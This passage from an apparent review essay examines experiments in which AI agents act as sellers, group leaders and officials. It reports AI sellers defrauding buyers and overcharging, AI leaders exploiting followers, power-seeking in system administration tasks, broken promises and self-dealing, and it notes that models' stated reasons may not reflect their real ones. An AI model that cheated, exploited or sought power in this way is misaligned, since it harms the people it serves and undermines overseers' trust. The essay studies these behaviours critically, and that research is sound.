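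Erlei and Meub changed the rules of the market and one line of the sellers' instructions. They gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the combined payoff of both. With "reputation", buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds. With "verifiability", buyers could see which treatment they had received, so a seller could not charge for the expensive one after giving the cheap one. The table shows the percentage of serious problems that sellers gave the cheap treatment in markets lasting 16 rounds. The human figures come from a similar experiment that Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published in 2011.

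| Seller | No rules | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73 | 64 | 53 | 36 |
| AI, no objective | 99.8 | 86.7 | 100 | 99.4 |
| AI, own payoff | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 100 |
| AI, fairness | 1.7 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| AI, total payoff | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 12.5 |

The two rules together halved this kind of fraud among people but barely changed it among AI sellers with selfish instructions or none. A one-sentence instruction about fairness or the total payoff nearly eliminated it. Reputation failed partly because the AI buyers did not use it; they chose sellers mainly by price and kept returning to ones that had cheated them.

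A liability rule required sellers to solve the buyer's problem, and the simulation enforced it by making it impossible to give too little treatment. Sellers with selfish instructions, or no instructions, overcharged instead. Erlei and Meub tested this rule only in one-round markets.

The better instructions could lose the seller money. Without rules, sellers told to maximise the total payoff set prices so low that they lost about 0.8 a round on average. A firm could not keep this up, but a public office could if taxpayers, whom the instruction did not mention, covered the loss.

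People also have to choose what an AI agent is told to pursue. In an earlier experiment (Erlei, 2025, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*), human sellers could delegate their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. The two objectives they chose most often were maximising the total payoff and serving only their own interest. Efficiency rose only when buyers could see the objective, in which case sellers who had chosen a generous one attracted more customers. A government that wanted honest AI administrators would therefore have reason to publish their instructions, so that outsiders could see whom the instructions favoured.

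### A test with newer models

These experiments used older models than governments could buy today, and no one seems to have repeated the three 2026 studies on current ones. The closest newer study, *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), uses GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol.

In their game, each of 30 agents can pay a running cost of 1 a round alone or join a group and share that cost. Joining costs a follower another 0.6, because the group's leader takes over the follower's decisions. The leader can also take 0.4 a round from any follower it chooses. Followers stay for five rounds at a time, after which any exploited follower has to leave.

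The threat of leaving protects followers only in small groups. When one member leaves a group of three, each remaining member's share of the cost rises from 0.33 to 0.50. In a group of ten, it rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, so the leader has much less reason to care about losing a member. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that the threat deters exploitation in groups of up to seven if nobody replaces the lost member.

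Luna agents ran ten simulated societies, in which groups repeatedly grew, exploited their members and broke up. Leaders took 104 percent of the gains from sharing costs when all 30 agents began in one group, which left followers slightly worse off than they would have been alone. The leaders' share was 92 percent when agents began independently.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then showed Sol the same situations that Luna's leaders had faced. In 1,988 of these decisions, Sol started new exploitation 41.8 percent of the time and Luna 31.8 percent. Both nearly always volunteered to lead, so volunteering revealed little about how they would act as leaders. When only Sol chose to exploit, most of its written explanations mentioned that new followers would replace those who left, while Luna's stressed the higher costs that would follow. These explanations may not give the real reasons for the decisions.

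This comparison is better evidence than the table of simulated governments that the choice of model matters, because it holds the rules and the situation constant. But it covers only two models from one company. Most public offices also lack the game's main safeguard, because a taxpayer, for example, cannot easily move to another tax office.

### Self-interest, instructions or imitation?

There is only weak evidence that the agents served themselves because they have some interest of their own that they carry from task to task. Erlei and Meub removed most of the fraud with one sentence, which would be surprising if a strong interest had caused the fraud. The agents also did not pursue money consistently. Seyedin and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own earnings, but when there was no manager to punish them, Claude and GPT-4o still gave away about half their tokens in almost every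 round.

*SysAdmin* (2026) tested for a related tendency, power-seeking, by giving seven leading models ordinary system administration tasks. An AI judge found it in 1.82 percent of tasks, and found it readily when researchers explicitly directed the models to seek power. These results are evidence against the strong general drive that the argument about instrumental goals predicts, at least in tasks like these. But the study counted 40 cases as genuine, and a busy AI administrator would have many more chances to seek power.

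Authority can also help a group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could make rules to fine one another, move resources or expel a member. These powers raised the whole group's chance of survival by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed all five.

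A simpler explanation is that the agents did what their prompts asked. Like the game with the manager, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of whether models break public promises, tells its players to maximise their final payout. Breaking a promise under that instruction shows that a model puts the payout before the promise, but not that it would seek money unasked. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments which found that models respond to contracts, to what others can observe and to how researchers describe the situation.

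Explicit instructions cannot explain all the cheating, because GPT-5.1 sellers given no objective cheated about as often as those told to maximise their own payoff. But the prompt for sellers with no objective still told them to pretend to be a participant, find a strategy and not break character, and it showed them their payoffs. The agents in the simulated governments had goals for their institutions, but the paper describes no personal payoff like the tokens in the other games.

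These cases fit a third explanation, that the models imitated people in similar roles. Their training text includes many novels, histories and news reports about corrupt officials. A model asked to write the next move of a Politburo short of fuel may invent a black market because such stories usually have one. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) similarly argues that a model's bias comes from patterns in its training text, not strategy, so a threat to its reputation would not correct it. That would fit the weak effect of reputation on the AI sellers, but the paper did not test whether imitation causes self-dealing.

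Vedanta and Kumaraguru partly tested this by removing the labels "communist", "socialist" and "US federal" from GPT-5 mini's prompts, and they saw a similar pattern of failures. But they do not report renaming the institutions, and a model would recognise a government with a Politburo without the label. They also found similar failures in a simulated stock market, which rules out politics as the only cause, though writing about stock markets is also full of fraud.

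The AI sellers' behavior is harder to explain as imitation, because they cheated more than the human participants did. If they were imitating anyone, it was probably the perfectly selfish player in economics textbooks. Imitation could still do harm, because an agent that controls a real account spends real money when it pays a bribe, even if it does so only because its character would.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving agents the same office, powers and opportunities to divert money while changing three things independently. The first is the payoff: the agent's own score might rise when it diverts money, or it might not. The second is the role, which could be a minister in a famously corrupt state, an auditor in an honest one, or an unnamed controller in an invented institution. The third is the instruction, which could mention personal gain, the office's assigned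 purpose, or neither. The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause | Diverting money no longer raises the score | An honest role replaces a corrupt one |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in the prompt | Diversion falls sharply | Little change |
| Imitation of the role | Little change | Diversion falls sharply |
| Standing interest | Diversion continues | Diversion continues |

An agent with a standing interest should also seek the same thing in every role, even when its instructions tell it to serve the office's purpose. Causes may combine, so the experiment should change the factors both separately and together.

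Researchers should use a ledger of what each agent actually transferred to measure diversion, so that a story about smugglers is not counted as theft. They would also need about 40 runs under each condition, four times as many as most of the simulated governments had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between corruption rates of 30 and 60 percent.
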